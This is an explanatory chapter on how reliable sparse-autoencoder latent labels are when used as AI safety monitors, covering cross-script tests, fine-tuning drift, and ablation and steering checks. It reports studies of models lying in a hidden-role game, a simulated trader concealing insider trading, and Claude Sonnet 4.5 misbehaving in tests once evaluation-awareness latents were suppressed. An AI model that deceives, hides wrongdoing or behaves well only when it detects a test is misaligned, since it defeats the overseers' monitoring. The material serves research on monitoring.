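An explainer writes a label from a few dozen passages run through one version of a model. A monitor then applies the label to whatever users write, possibly in other languages, and often to later versions of the model. The label scores in the previous section mostly come from text similar to the original passages, so a good score is weak evidence that a label will hold on different text or a later version.

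### The same sentence in two scripts

Serbian allows an unusually clean test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed table of letters converts one into the other without loss. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used this to change a text's alphabet while keeping its language, wording and meaning.

Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations of news, children's non-fiction and travel guides. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each version, and native speakers checked and corrected the paraphrases. Karne ran all the originals and paraphrases through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which latents fired on the last token, using SAEs with 16,384 latents and a budget of 10 to 20 active latents at a time.

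Many latents respond to meaning across languages. Karne measured the overlap between two texts as the number of latents active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. The overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase averaged 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each text has 20 active latents, that is about 11 shared latents for paraphrases and 5 for unrelated sentences. Serbian text written in the language's two scripts had an overlap of 0.73, or about 17 shared latents.

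To test the labels, Karne collected pairs of a latent and a sentence. A pair qualified if the latent fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which differ in language, script and wording. Karne then looked up the latent's automatic label on Neuronpedia and had a language model discard labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language. This left between 1,072 and 2,236 pairs in each of four layers. For each version c of the sentences, the miss rate is:

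    miss rate(c) = pairs whose latent does not fire on version c / all pairs

A latent labeled "mice" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about diabetic mice, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version, so this pair of latent and sentence counts as a miss only for Serbian Cyrillic.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
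|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

In layer 53, the latents missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the English paraphrases, averaged over the two scripts, compared with 1.4 times as often in layer 16. The gap between the scripts also grew with depth, from almost nothing to 35%. Smaller Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern. In the deepest layer tested of the 1B model, latents missed 54% of the Serbian versions and 6% of the English paraphrases.

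Karne suggests that latents are less reliable on forms of text that the model rarely saw in training. English makes up 40% to 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%, probably more of it in Latin script than in Cyrillic. Miss rates rise as these shares fall, but the three languages also differ in many other ways. Comparing Serbian in its two scripts is a better test because little else differs between them. Gemma splits the Cyrillic text into about 15% more tokens, but this explained only 3% of the variation in the overlap between the scripts.

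### What counts as a miss

These rates aren't direct estimates of an alarm's recall. Karne chose latents that fire on the English original, and an English paraphrase shares many words with it, which gives English an advantage over Serbian. Karne therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds. The selection doesn't affect the comparison between the Serbian scripts, because Karne used no Serbian text to choose the latents.

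The last-token reading matters more for a live monitor, because a monitor reads every token. The "mice" latent could have fired on the Serbian word for mice and stopped firing by the end of the sentence. The SAEs also allowed few latents to be active at once, which may have raised the miss rates, since such SAEs tended to have latents with low recall in the first-letter tests. Karne found similar overlaps between texts with a wider dictionary and with more active latents, but tested the labels in only one configuration.

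Some of the change with depth may come from how selective the latents are. They fired on about 22% of unrelated Serbian Cyrillic sentences in layer 16 and 4% in layer 53. A latent that fires on a fifth of all sentences will rarely fail to fire on a translation, whatever it responds to.

Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of cases the label at least partly described the latent's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a latent labelled "historical events" had fired on the English sentence about a photographer who died in hospital. When the concept is absent, the label has left out part of what makes the latent fire, and the miss isn't a failure to detect the labelled concept. Only one person judged the sentences, and that person knew which script the latent had missed. The check also doesn't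 give a corrected miss rate, because the sentences on which the latents did fire may lack the concept just as often.

The difference between scripts was about the same when Karne included the latents whose labels had been discarded, and labels from a second language model gave nearly the same ratios. So the weakness seems to lie in the latents. A better explainer couldn't make the "mice" latent fire on Cyrillic text, but if it were given examples in several languages, as Karne recommends, it could write a label that mentions the gap.

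### Text about deception and acts of deception

A new setting can also show that a label is ambiguous. In the party game described earlier, latents labelled for deception did not activate during most of the lies that language models told about their faction. DeLeeuw and colleagues had picked these latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 by searching the labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Those that did not activate included ones labelled "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts".

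Deception labels probably refer to deception as a topic, as suggested earlier, because an explainer can recognise a news report about fraud but usually can't tell whether the writer of an ordinary sentence was lying. An operator, however, will probably read the label as a sign that deception is occurring.

Two versions of the game show how the meanings differ. The factions are Liberals and Fascists in the standard version, and Truthers and Liars in another. The honest Liberal in the table is hypothetical, but models in the study gave answers like the other three.

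| | The speaker tells the truth | The speaker lies |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deception | A Liberal: "I am a Liberal" | The Fascist Leader: "I am a Liberal" |
| Mention of deception | A Liar: "I am aligned with the Liars" | The leader of the Truthers: "I am a Liar" |

A latent for the topic should fire in the bottom row, and a latent for the act should fire in the right column. The sentences in the top row are identical, but their activations can differ because the preceding text includes the speaker's secret role. The typical lie in the standard game belongs in the top right, where a topic latent should not fire.

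However, the rules of the game mention deception repeatedly and include a law against lying in speeches. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't specify whether they ran the SAE on the rules or only on the model's speech. If they included the rules, a latent that tracks the topic of deception should have fired there, and its failure to fire would mean that the label is wrong even as the name of a topic. If they used only the speech, we would expect a topic latent not to fire.

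The latent that did fire, "secrecy in interactions", hasn't been shown to detect lies either. The game is about hidden roles and secret loyalties, so a latent for the topic of secrecy might fire just as often when an honest player speaks. The study didn't test this, and the researchers list further control conditions as future work.

The evidence is also thin, because the researchers name five latents but don't report how many transcripts they examined or how often each latent fired. They searched by label, so they would have missed any latent that responds to lying but has an unrelated name. They also took the latents' numbers from one dictionary and later used "the IT version of the SAE", the dictionary for the instruction-tuned model. If that dictionary was trained separately, its latent 14,971 would have nothing to do with betrayal. The researchers did see the same lack of activation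 in selected transcripts of a simulated stock trader who hides insider trading, but the study is better evidence of what a deception label leaves uncertain than of how often such labels fail.

A second experiment in the study, on Llama models, has the same ambiguity. The researchers gave the 70B model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading. They found that the latents' overall activity, analyzed without labels, separated the cases where the model made the trade from those where it refused. They take this as a sign that SAEs can help assess compliance. But in the 8B model's dictionary, the latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These labels would fit any order to buy shares, legal or not. Legal trades would have been a useful control, because a pattern that also appeared in them couldn't be a sign of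 wrongdoing.

### When fine-tuning changes the model

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The operator may then have only an SAE and labels made for the old model.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's latents. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and applied the original model's SAEs to the copies without adjustment. The table compares each model before and after training, using cosine similarity on held-out examples of the same task. The latent values come from a dictionary of 262,144 latents.

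| Task | Training examples | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The activations barely changed direction, but the latents changed substantially, especially in the late layer. This can happen when most of an activation is the same for every token. Suppose an activation is (10, 2, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 2) afterwards. The cosine similarity between the two is 100/104, or 0.96. An SAE that first subtracts a constant offset of (10, 0, 0) is left with (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which are perpendicular, so one latent might fire before the update and a different one after it. Chopra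 doesn't test this explanation, but these SAEs do subtract a learned offset.

Similarity falls if latents fire more strongly or weakly, if the model now represents the text differently and the labels are still correct, or if latents have begun to respond to something else. Only in the last case has a label become wrong, so a similarity of 0.557 doesn't mean that 44% of the labels are wrong. The measurements cover only text from the task on which Chopra trained each copy, and similarity may have fallen less on other text.

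To find the latents affected by fine-tuning, Chopra nudged the original model's activations along the main directions of change and recorded which latents switched on or off. For the sentence-judging task, four of the ten latents found in layer 22 had labels about program code, although the task contains no code. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features. The labels might instead be too narrow, and the latents might respond to something that code shares with the task, such as a rigid format. Either way, an operator watching a "code" latent might see its alarms change after an update unrelated to code.

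Researchers disagree about how well SAEs trained on a base model, which has learned only to predict text, work on the chat model made from it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, "SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models", as evidence that SAEs often transfer. Chopra cites the same post as evidence that SAE reconstructions are fragile after fine-tuning. Even a good reconstruction would show only that the base model's SAE can still rebuild the chat model's activations, not that each latent fires on the same kind of text.

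Another approach is to train one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models at once. Each latent has one decoder direction for the base model and another for the chat model. If the base direction is near zero in length, the latent appears to exist only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues describe two ways this can mislead in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). The sparsity penalty can shrink the base direction to zero even though the latent helps to reconstruct the base model's activations. The base model may also represent the same concept through a different combination of latents. Counting the latents that look chat-only could therefore exaggerate how many concepts appeared during chat training. To check whether a latent is new, they find the scale at which its chat direction best reconstructs the base model's activations. A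 scale near zero suggests that the latent is new.

### When the dictionary changes too

An operator can also adapt the SAE to each new model. Gupte and colleagues tested this over five rounds of training in which a model learned only from text written by its previous version. They trained a control model on real text for the same number of steps. Compared with the control, the original SAE reconstructed the activations of the model trained on its own output less and less accurately. In Gemma 2 2B, the early layer hardly changed and the late layer changed most, which agrees with Chopra's results.

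Fine-tuning the SAE on each new version removed most of this gap. In Pythia-160M, however, a probe reading only the most useful latent still recognised concepts less well than in the control, while a probe reading all the latents did about as well. The information had remained but spread over more latents, so someone watching a single latent would have lost recall even though the reconstruction looked good.

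A simplified autoencoder without a sparsity penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose two latents have the values (1, 0) on medical text and (0, 1) on legal text. If training rotates their directions by 45 degrees, the values become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, and a probe that reads both latents can still separate the texts, but the first latent now has the same value on both. A real SAE doesn't allow negative values, and its sparsity penalty discourages this kind of mixing, so the example shows only that latents can change while the reconstruction stays good. In Gemma 2 2B, adapting the SAE also mostly repaired the single-latent probes.

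These results may overstate the effect of an ordinary update because the model had deteriorated badly. After five rounds, Pythia's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, was more than twice the control's. The results may also understate the effect, because Gupte and colleagues report the difference from the control, and training on real text changes a model too. An operator needs to know the total change since the labels were written. Gupte and colleagues also ran each training sequence only once.

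Old labels don't carry over to an SAE retrained from scratch. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), compared nine SAEs that differed only in random seed. About 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The share would be higher with a single new SAE, since each additional SAE gives another chance of a match. In the GPT-2 comparison described earlier, only 6% of latents had no match, so the figure depends heavily on the dictionaries and probably on how strictly researchers match latents.

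Neither Chopra nor Gupte and colleagues measured the share of latents whose labels still fit after an update. That would require collecting new firings from the updated model and scoring the old labels on them.

### Checks before using a label in a new setting

Suppose a company has a monitor with a "personal data" latent, tested on English, and wants to use it for Serbian customers. It should collect Serbian messages with and without personal data, in Cyrillic and Latin script, and run the monitor on every token with its usual threshold. Translations of the English test messages would show whether the language itself makes a difference. The messages without personal data should include text that resembles personal data as well as unrelated text.

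The size of the test limits how precisely it can measure the latent's miss rate. If the latent misses 30 of 100 messages that contain personal data, the true miss rate is probably between 22% and 40%. If it misses none of the 100, the true rate could still be about 3%.

For a label such as "deception", the test needs examples from all four cells of the earlier table. The most informative pair is the same sentence said once truthfully and once as a lie. If the latent fires equally often on both, it can't detect that kind of lie, even if its label scores well on ordinary text.

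After a model update, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of text and compare each watched latent separately, because an average over the whole dictionary could hide a large change in one latent. If a latent now fires on passages that don't fit its label, it needs a new label. If its firings still fit, the label is still accurate, but the alarm's recall may have fallen because the latent misses more of the true cases. Lowering the threshold recovers only the missed cases on which the latent still fires weakly.

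Reconstruction error takes little compute to measure, and a rise in it is a sign that the SAE no longer suits the model, although an unchanged error doesn't rule out problems with individual latents. Perplexity is not a substitute for this check. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) warns that perplexity can overlook damage to latents when a developer compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. An operator with many monitors may be able to choose which to retest first. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that information available before retesting helped predict which probes would deteriorate, though it studied probes rather than labelled latents.

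If the operator adapts the SAE to the new model, the old labels and thresholds need testing again.

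## Whether the model uses the feature as its label suggests

A latent can fire on exactly the text its label describes and still have little effect on what the model writes next, as in the Kobe Bryant example. Researchers test whether a model uses a latent by changing the activations while the model is running and seeing how this affects the output.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a latent's contribution. If latent i has the value zᵢ on a token and its decoder direction is dᵢ, the researcher replaces the activation h with

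    h′ = h − zᵢ dᵢ

and lets the later layers run as usual. If the output changes, it depended on that contribution. If it stays the same, the model may have had the information from another source as well. Researchers often measure the change in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 3 logits, and two latents each add 2 to that lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still "Mary". Removing both puts "John" ahead by 1.

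Steering adds a multiple of the direction, whether or not the latent is firing:

    h′ = h + α dᵢ

A positive α strengthens the direction and a negative α suppresses it. If the behaviour changes, the direction can influence it at that strength. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction in normal operation, because a large α can produce activations that no real text would cause.

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the names in a sentence. The researcher runs the model on both, copies one part of the internal state from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves towards that of the first:

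    recovery = (patched − second) / (first − second)

If the lead of "Mary" is 4 in the first run, 0 in the second and 1 after patching, the recovery is 0.25. Patching locates the information that the output depends on, but identifies it only as whatever differs between the two prompts.

| Test | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking when the latent fires | The latent tracks something in the text or the model's state | Whether the output depends on it |
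| Ablation | The output depends on the latent's contribution in these cases | What the contribution means, and what happens in other contexts |
| Steering | The direction can change the output | Whether the model normally uses it |
| Patching | This part of the state carries a difference that affects the output | Which latent represents it, and under what label |

### Reading and writing

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a latent as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector reads from the residual stream and determines whether the latent fires. When the latent fires, the decoder vector writes into the stream. A live monitor's SAE normally reads activations without changing them, so "writes" here refers to the part of the activation that the SAE attributes to the latent and that later layers can use.

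A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can differ considerably. In Gemma 2 9B, their average cosine similarity was about 0.8 in most layers but only about 0.55 in some early ones, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was lower throughout. A label written from activating text describes what the encoder reads, but ablation tests what the decoder writes by removing its contribution.

Liu and Deng predict what a latent reads and what it writes from the model's weights, without any example text. For reading, they compare the latent's encoder vector with the model's vector for each input token. For writing, they compare its decoder vector with the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. They call a latent "semantic" if its ten best-matching tokens resemble each other in both spelling and meaning, and a few tokens dominate the scores.

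On the writing side, about 25% of latents qualified in the average layer of the two Gemma 2 models. This share depends largely on the cut-offs, and it ranged from 10% to 50% as Liu and Deng made them stricter or looser. The pattern across layers was less sensitive to the cut-offs. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early latents pointed to a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half of those in the last layer did. On the reading side, the early latents were the ones that matched coherent groups. An early latent labelled "freezing", for example, might activate on the word without making the model any more likely to write it.

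Liu and Deng tested the writing predictions by ablating 100 semantic latents in each of eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each with a non-semantic latent that fired on the same token and had a decoder vector of similar length. Removing the semantic latent changed the logit of its predicted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while the median for the comparison latents was at most 0.13. The effect therefore depends on the direction removed. However, they tested each latent only on the prompt where it fired most strongly, so its effect on ordinary text may be much smaller.

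Other latents influence which tokens the model's attention heads copy from. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It forms a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each earlier one, and copies mostly from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Liu and Deng found latents whose decoder vectors strongly shape a query or a key in the next layer. Judged by the median in each layer tested, ablating a query latent changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as ablating a comparison latent. For key latents, the figure was 9 to 37 times. A label based on the text around a latent's firings would probably omit this role.

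### How splitting hides a latent's role

Splitting a feature across latents can make a latent look unimportant even when the model relies on the feature. Liu and Deng show this with a direction x that shapes a query. A latent with the decoder vector x gets a score s for a given key. If a wider dictionary represents x as the sum of two latents, αx and (1 − α)x, the first gets a score of only αs. When α is one half, a key that led another by 4 on the original latent leads by only 2 on each new one. Attention depends on the exponential of the scores, so the preference for that key, measured on one latent, shrinks from about 55 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Both latents may then fail a test for strong influence, although their scores still add up to s.

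They offer splitting as one possible reason why only 10% of the latents for Llama 3.1 8B counted as query specialists, compared with 54% for Gemma 2 9B. The Llama dictionary had twice as many latents. However, they didn't measure splitting, and the models differ in many other ways.

The derivation also assumes that the two new latents point the same way and fire together, but in the splitting described earlier, narrower latents usually fire on different parts of the text. A "labrador" latent that includes "dog" would represent all of "dog" on text about labradors, so ablating it could have a large effect there but would have none on text about poodles. If eleven latents divide the text about San Francisco equally, ablating one affects only one passage in eleven, and its average effect over all the passages is an eleventh that of a single general latent. An operator who wants to know whether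 the model uses "San Francisco" needs to ablate all eleven together.

### Names in GPT-2 small

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) applied several of these tests to the same latents. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The sentences used 16 names, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one in every sentence, by an average of 3.73 logits.

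Patching traced the answer to particular attention heads. Copying the output of one head in layer 9 from one sentence to another with different names recovered 102% of the difference between the model's outputs on the two sentences. Doing the same with a head in layer 10 recovered −54%, meaning that the output moved in the opposite direction.

Munigety then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on activations from the last token of 2,000 such sentences. For every name, at least one latent had an average value of 30 to 52 when that person was the recipient and no more than 7 when that person was the giver. An explainer could reasonably label one of them "Mary is the recipient".

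In the first test, each of the ten most selective latents had a threshold that perfectly separated the 50 sentences in which its name was the answer from 200 others. The 200 others didn't contain the name at all, so a latent for "Mary is mentioned" would have scored just as well. The gap between the averages for recipients and givers suggests that the latents distinguish the two roles, although it isn't a detection score. The test also couldn't separate "Mary is the recipient" from "the model is about to write 'Mary'", because the model never made a mistake. That difference would matter to an operator who wants to catch the model naming the wrong person.

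Ablating one of these latents reduced its name's lead by 0.67 logits on average and hardly affected sentences with other answers. This roughly halved the odds in favour of the right name, from about 43:1 to 22:1. The latents therefore influence the output in the way their labels suggest, but the model doesn't need any one of them. When Munigety ablated fifteen at once, the model still got 98% of the sentences right, and its average lead fell only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits.

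Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways of reaching the answer. The fifteen ablations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Each sentence has only one right answer, and the ten most selective latents respond to ten different names, so most of the fifteen ablated latents were irrelevant to any given sentence. A better test would remove every latent that responds to the same name.

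### Selectivity and effect

Among the ten latents, the more selective ones tended to have less effect when ablated (correlation −0.56). Munigety measured selectivity by dividing a latent's average value when its name is the recipient by its average when the same name is the giver. The latents for Sid and Eve had ratios of 321 and 165, but ablating them reduced the lead by only 0.34 and 0.30. The latents for Jane, Tom and Mary had ratios between 9 and 19, and ablating each reduced the lead by about 1.

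Ten latents are too few to establish a negative relationship. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.88 to +0.10, and without Sid and Eve the correlation is only about −0.24. The ratio is also very sensitive to small values in its denominator. A latent that averages 40 for recipients has a ratio of 80 if it averages 0.5 for givers, and 320 if it averages 0.125.

The effects also varied between tests. In a later experiment on the original sentence form, ablating the Sid latent reduced the lead by 0.85, compared with 0.34 in the earlier test. These results are a good reason not to assume that the most selective latents on a watch list matter most to the model, but they don't show that highly selective latents matter less.

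### Firing and effect after rewording

Munigety next changed the sentences, using new places and objects in one version and a new structure in the other: "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to".

| | Original | New places and objects | New form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the right name | 3.73 | 3.47 | 3.22 |
| Recovery from the main attention head | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
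| Detection score (AUC) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average effect of ablating a name's latent | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

In the new form, all ten latents still fired strongly on their own names, with values only 10% to 20% lower. The average effect of ablating them fell by about half, with drops ranging from 0.92 to 0.74 for Mary to 0.85 to 0.08 for Sid. The weaker firing explains only a small part of this. The model still used the same attention head, so the latents' contribution to that head's computation must have changed. A possible reason is that the SAE was trained only on the original form, so its directions fitted the reworded activations less well.

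Munigety also tried eight names that the SAE hadn't seen in training, and none of the ten selective latents was the strongest for any of them. Three other latents were the strongest instead: one for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. The model still chose the right name every time. A monitor that watched only the original ten latents would have had no suitable latent for these names, and the other three couldn't by themselves tell Anna from Mark.

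All of this evidence comes from a single-author preprint that tested one small model on one sentence template. The SAE was also tiny and was trained only on such sentences. The study shows that a feature can fire reliably without having a reliable effect, but not how often this happens in the models that companies monitor.

### A latent that steers but never fires

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built an audit around the same distinction. The main experiment uses an artificial network that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions. During training, the network dropped the ten least important features and kept 22. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the closest decoder direction, counting a latent that points exactly the opposite way as a perfect match. Researchers often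 treat a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more as proof that an SAE has recovered a feature.

Bal then tested each match in three ways:

- The fired fraction is the share of examples containing the feature on which the latent fires.
- Ablation specificity is the drop in the feature's output when the latent is removed, divided by the average change in the other outputs.
- Steering specificity is the corresponding ratio when the feature is absent and the researcher forces the latent on.

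Bal treats ablation specificity as validation for reading and steering specificity as validation for writing, and advises validating a latent for the operator's intended use. Liu and Deng classify ablation differently, because it removes what the latent writes. Ablation depends on both reading and writing. It can have an effect only if the latent fires, so a strong effect confirms that the latent reads something. A weak effect is ambiguous, because a latent can fire every time and still contribute little, as the name latents did. For a monitor, the direct test is whether the latent fires when the feature is present and not when it is absent. The fired fraction measures only how often it fires when the feature is present.

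The audit's most prominent figure is that up to 77% of features were "causally inert". This figure comes from a deliberately poor SAE that allowed 13 active latents, in which 17 of the 22 best-matching latents never fired in 500 examples of their feature. Bal says in the abstract that these features passed the 0.90 bar, but identifies only one in the body of the paper that did, with a similarity of 0.92. SAEs of this kind recovered 11% of the features on average, which would be two or three of the 22. The 77% therefore consists mostly of latents that were poor matches for their features. In the better SAE, which allowed four active latents, all 22 matches passed the bar and two never fired.

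Bal later retrained both SAEs with stricter control over the order of calculations, which led to different weights:

| | Better SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First run: best matches that never fired | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| After retraining: matches above 0.90 that never fired | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |

The two rows count different things, so the fall from 17 to 3 doesn't measure an improvement. But the poor SAE recovered 18 features this time, far more than the earlier average, which shows how much a result can depend on one training run. On a Windows computer the count was 4 of 19, because rounding differences moved a borderline feature past the threshold. Bal recommends repeating the tests every time someone retrains an SAE.

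Five matches failed completely as detectors but worked well for steering. The network from the first section that stored "French" as a positive number and "dog" as a negative one shows how this happens. An SAE can represent both with one latent along that line, but a latent can't take negative values, so it fires on French and never on dogs. Its direction still matches "dog" perfectly if the comparison ignores the sign. A researcher can make the network output "dog" by forcing the latent to a negative value, which the encoder would never produce.

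Bal found this arrangement twice in the better SAE and three times in the poor one. The latents never fired for the feature in question, so ablating them had no effect, but their steering specificities were between 143 and 310. Two pairs of features appear in both SAEs, so the five cases cover only three pairs, all in one artificial network. The error also requires a particular labelling mistake. A label based on the text that activates the latent would correctly be "French". Someone who chose the latent for its direction and tested it only by steering could put it on a watch list for dogs, even though it never fires for them.

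Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match. One of the seven matched latents never fired in the audit, though it may have fired earlier in the prompts, since the audit read only the last token of each. One in seven is 14%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The median ablation specificity for the seven was 1.6, compared with 134 for the better SAE in the artificial network. Removing a latent in GPT-2 small therefore affected words for its own concept only slightly more than words for the other concepts.

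### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-documented case in a large commercial model concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model in 2025, describes how researchers compared an early version with the final one to find the latents whose activity on tests of misbehaviour had risen most during training. Four stood out, and researchers replaced their automatic labels with ones they wrote themselves: "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety".

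The rise could mean that the model had learned to recognise tests and behaved well partly for that reason. To find out, the researchers steered against the four latents at every token. They did the same with six other latents, such as "Living in a simulation or dream", and with four directions obtained by comparing pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt describes an AI being tested and the second describes an AI talking with a user.

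The main test had 100 scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude remarked on being tested in more than 80% of its answers and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the fourteen directions made these remarks less frequent. Suppressing some of them also led to misbehaviour, usually in 1% to 5% of the scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% without steering. When the researchers suppressed ten random latents with equal force as a control, the remarks declined less and Claude never misbehaved.

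The results depended on the scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. In a set about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero, although Claude had remarked on being tested in only 10% of those answers before suppression.

The random controls make it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. The experiment therefore shows that some of these directions can influence whether Claude behaves well in a test, but it doesn't establish that any of the latents means "this is a test". The latent labelled "Fake or suspicious content" also makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely, and many of the scenarios involve fraud. Suppressing it might make the model less sensitive to signs of wrongdoing without changing whether it represents the situation as real.

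Some of the evidence counts against that rival label. One of the directions that caused misbehaviour came from the pair of prompts about testing and conversation, which mention no wrongdoing. In another scenario, with the "Fake or suspicious content" latent suppressed, Claude trained a system on forbidden user data while acknowledging that this broke the rules, so it had noticed the problem. The first finding supports evaluation awareness as an explanation for the directions as a group, but it can't confirm the label of an individual latent. To check that label, researchers could compare the latent's activity on harmless but obviously staged scenarios and on realistic accounts of fraud.

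Anthropic also suggests that a direction might combine evaluation awareness with a tendency to behave ethically, although it considers this unlikely given the text on which the latents activate. It adds that steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning in one case, and that writing remarks such as "this is a test" might itself prompt the model to act carefully. If so, a latent that mainly controls the remarks would produce the same results as one that represents the model's recognition that it is being tested.

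The researchers also checked whether the four latents predicted behaviour without steering. They collected 1,000 answers from the early version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the latents separated good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. An operator couldn't have used them to detect misbehaviour, even though suppressing one of them could cause it. The name latents in GPT-2 small showed the opposite pattern, with perfect detection but a modest effect.

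Anthropic reports in the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, and that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. The first claim is about what someone could read from the activations. A probe could make the same distinction without any labelled latent, so the claim doesn't support a particular label.

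### When reliable reading is enough

A monitor doesn't intervene in the model, so it may not matter whether its latents have any effect. Munigety makes this argument for operators who want to know whether the model is representing a certain name. On the reworded sentences, the latents still separated the two groups perfectly, although their ablation effect had halved. Redundancy isn't necessarily a problem either. If a model represents a name in five ways and the monitor reads one of them, the monitor still works as long as that one is present whenever the others are.

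This reply is sound when the alarm is about information in the text. For a "personal data" alarm, the previous section's tests on users' own languages and kinds of text are enough, and a latent that the model does not use would work as well as one that it uses.

An alarm about behaviour needs a different test, though not necessarily a causal one. For "deception", the test is whether the latent distinguishes lies from honest statements, as described in the previous section. A latent that does this on new examples is useful even if ablating it changes nothing. The evaluation-awareness latents show that a strong steering effect doesn't make up for failing such a test.

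An operator who draws a conclusion about causes needs more than a reading of the latent. For example, the claim "The model refused because it recognised a test" needs evidence that the refusal depends on the recognition. Causal evidence also matters when the operator plans to suppress the latent in response to an alarm. In the reworded sentences, a monitor with a suitable threshold could have detected every case in which Sid was the recipient, but ablating the latent would have reduced the model's lead for "Sid" by only 0.08 logits.

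## Error rates of monitors that run during generation

A live monitor scores every token, combines the token scores into one score for the session, and raises an alarm if that score passes a threshold, so operators seldom see individual token scores. In larger systems, a second, slower check then decides whether a person should review the alarm. Precision and recall depend on all these steps as well as on the latent or probe that produces the scores.

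### From token scores to a session score

People who build monitors have to choose a layer and a position to read from. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a personal-data detector that the company, which sells interpretability tools, built for Rakuten. The detector reads each token's activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers, at the end of layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B.

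Other monitors read only where an error becomes visible. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied models that can call software tools. These models can call a tool when none applies, fail to call one they need, or call the right tool with the wrong values. To detect the first two errors, they read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or the end of the model's reasoning if it reasons first. To detect wrong values, they averaged over the whole tool call, which still leaves time to stop the call before the tool runs.

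Reading activations is practical even in very large models. In Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*, engineers modified the software that serves Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, and collected 3 billion activations in one night. Scoring activations also takes little computing power. On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, and the encoder of Goodfire's SAE, which has 32,768 latents, needs about 134 million. The model itself needs roughly 8 billion, about one for each parameter, so even the SAE adds less than 2%.

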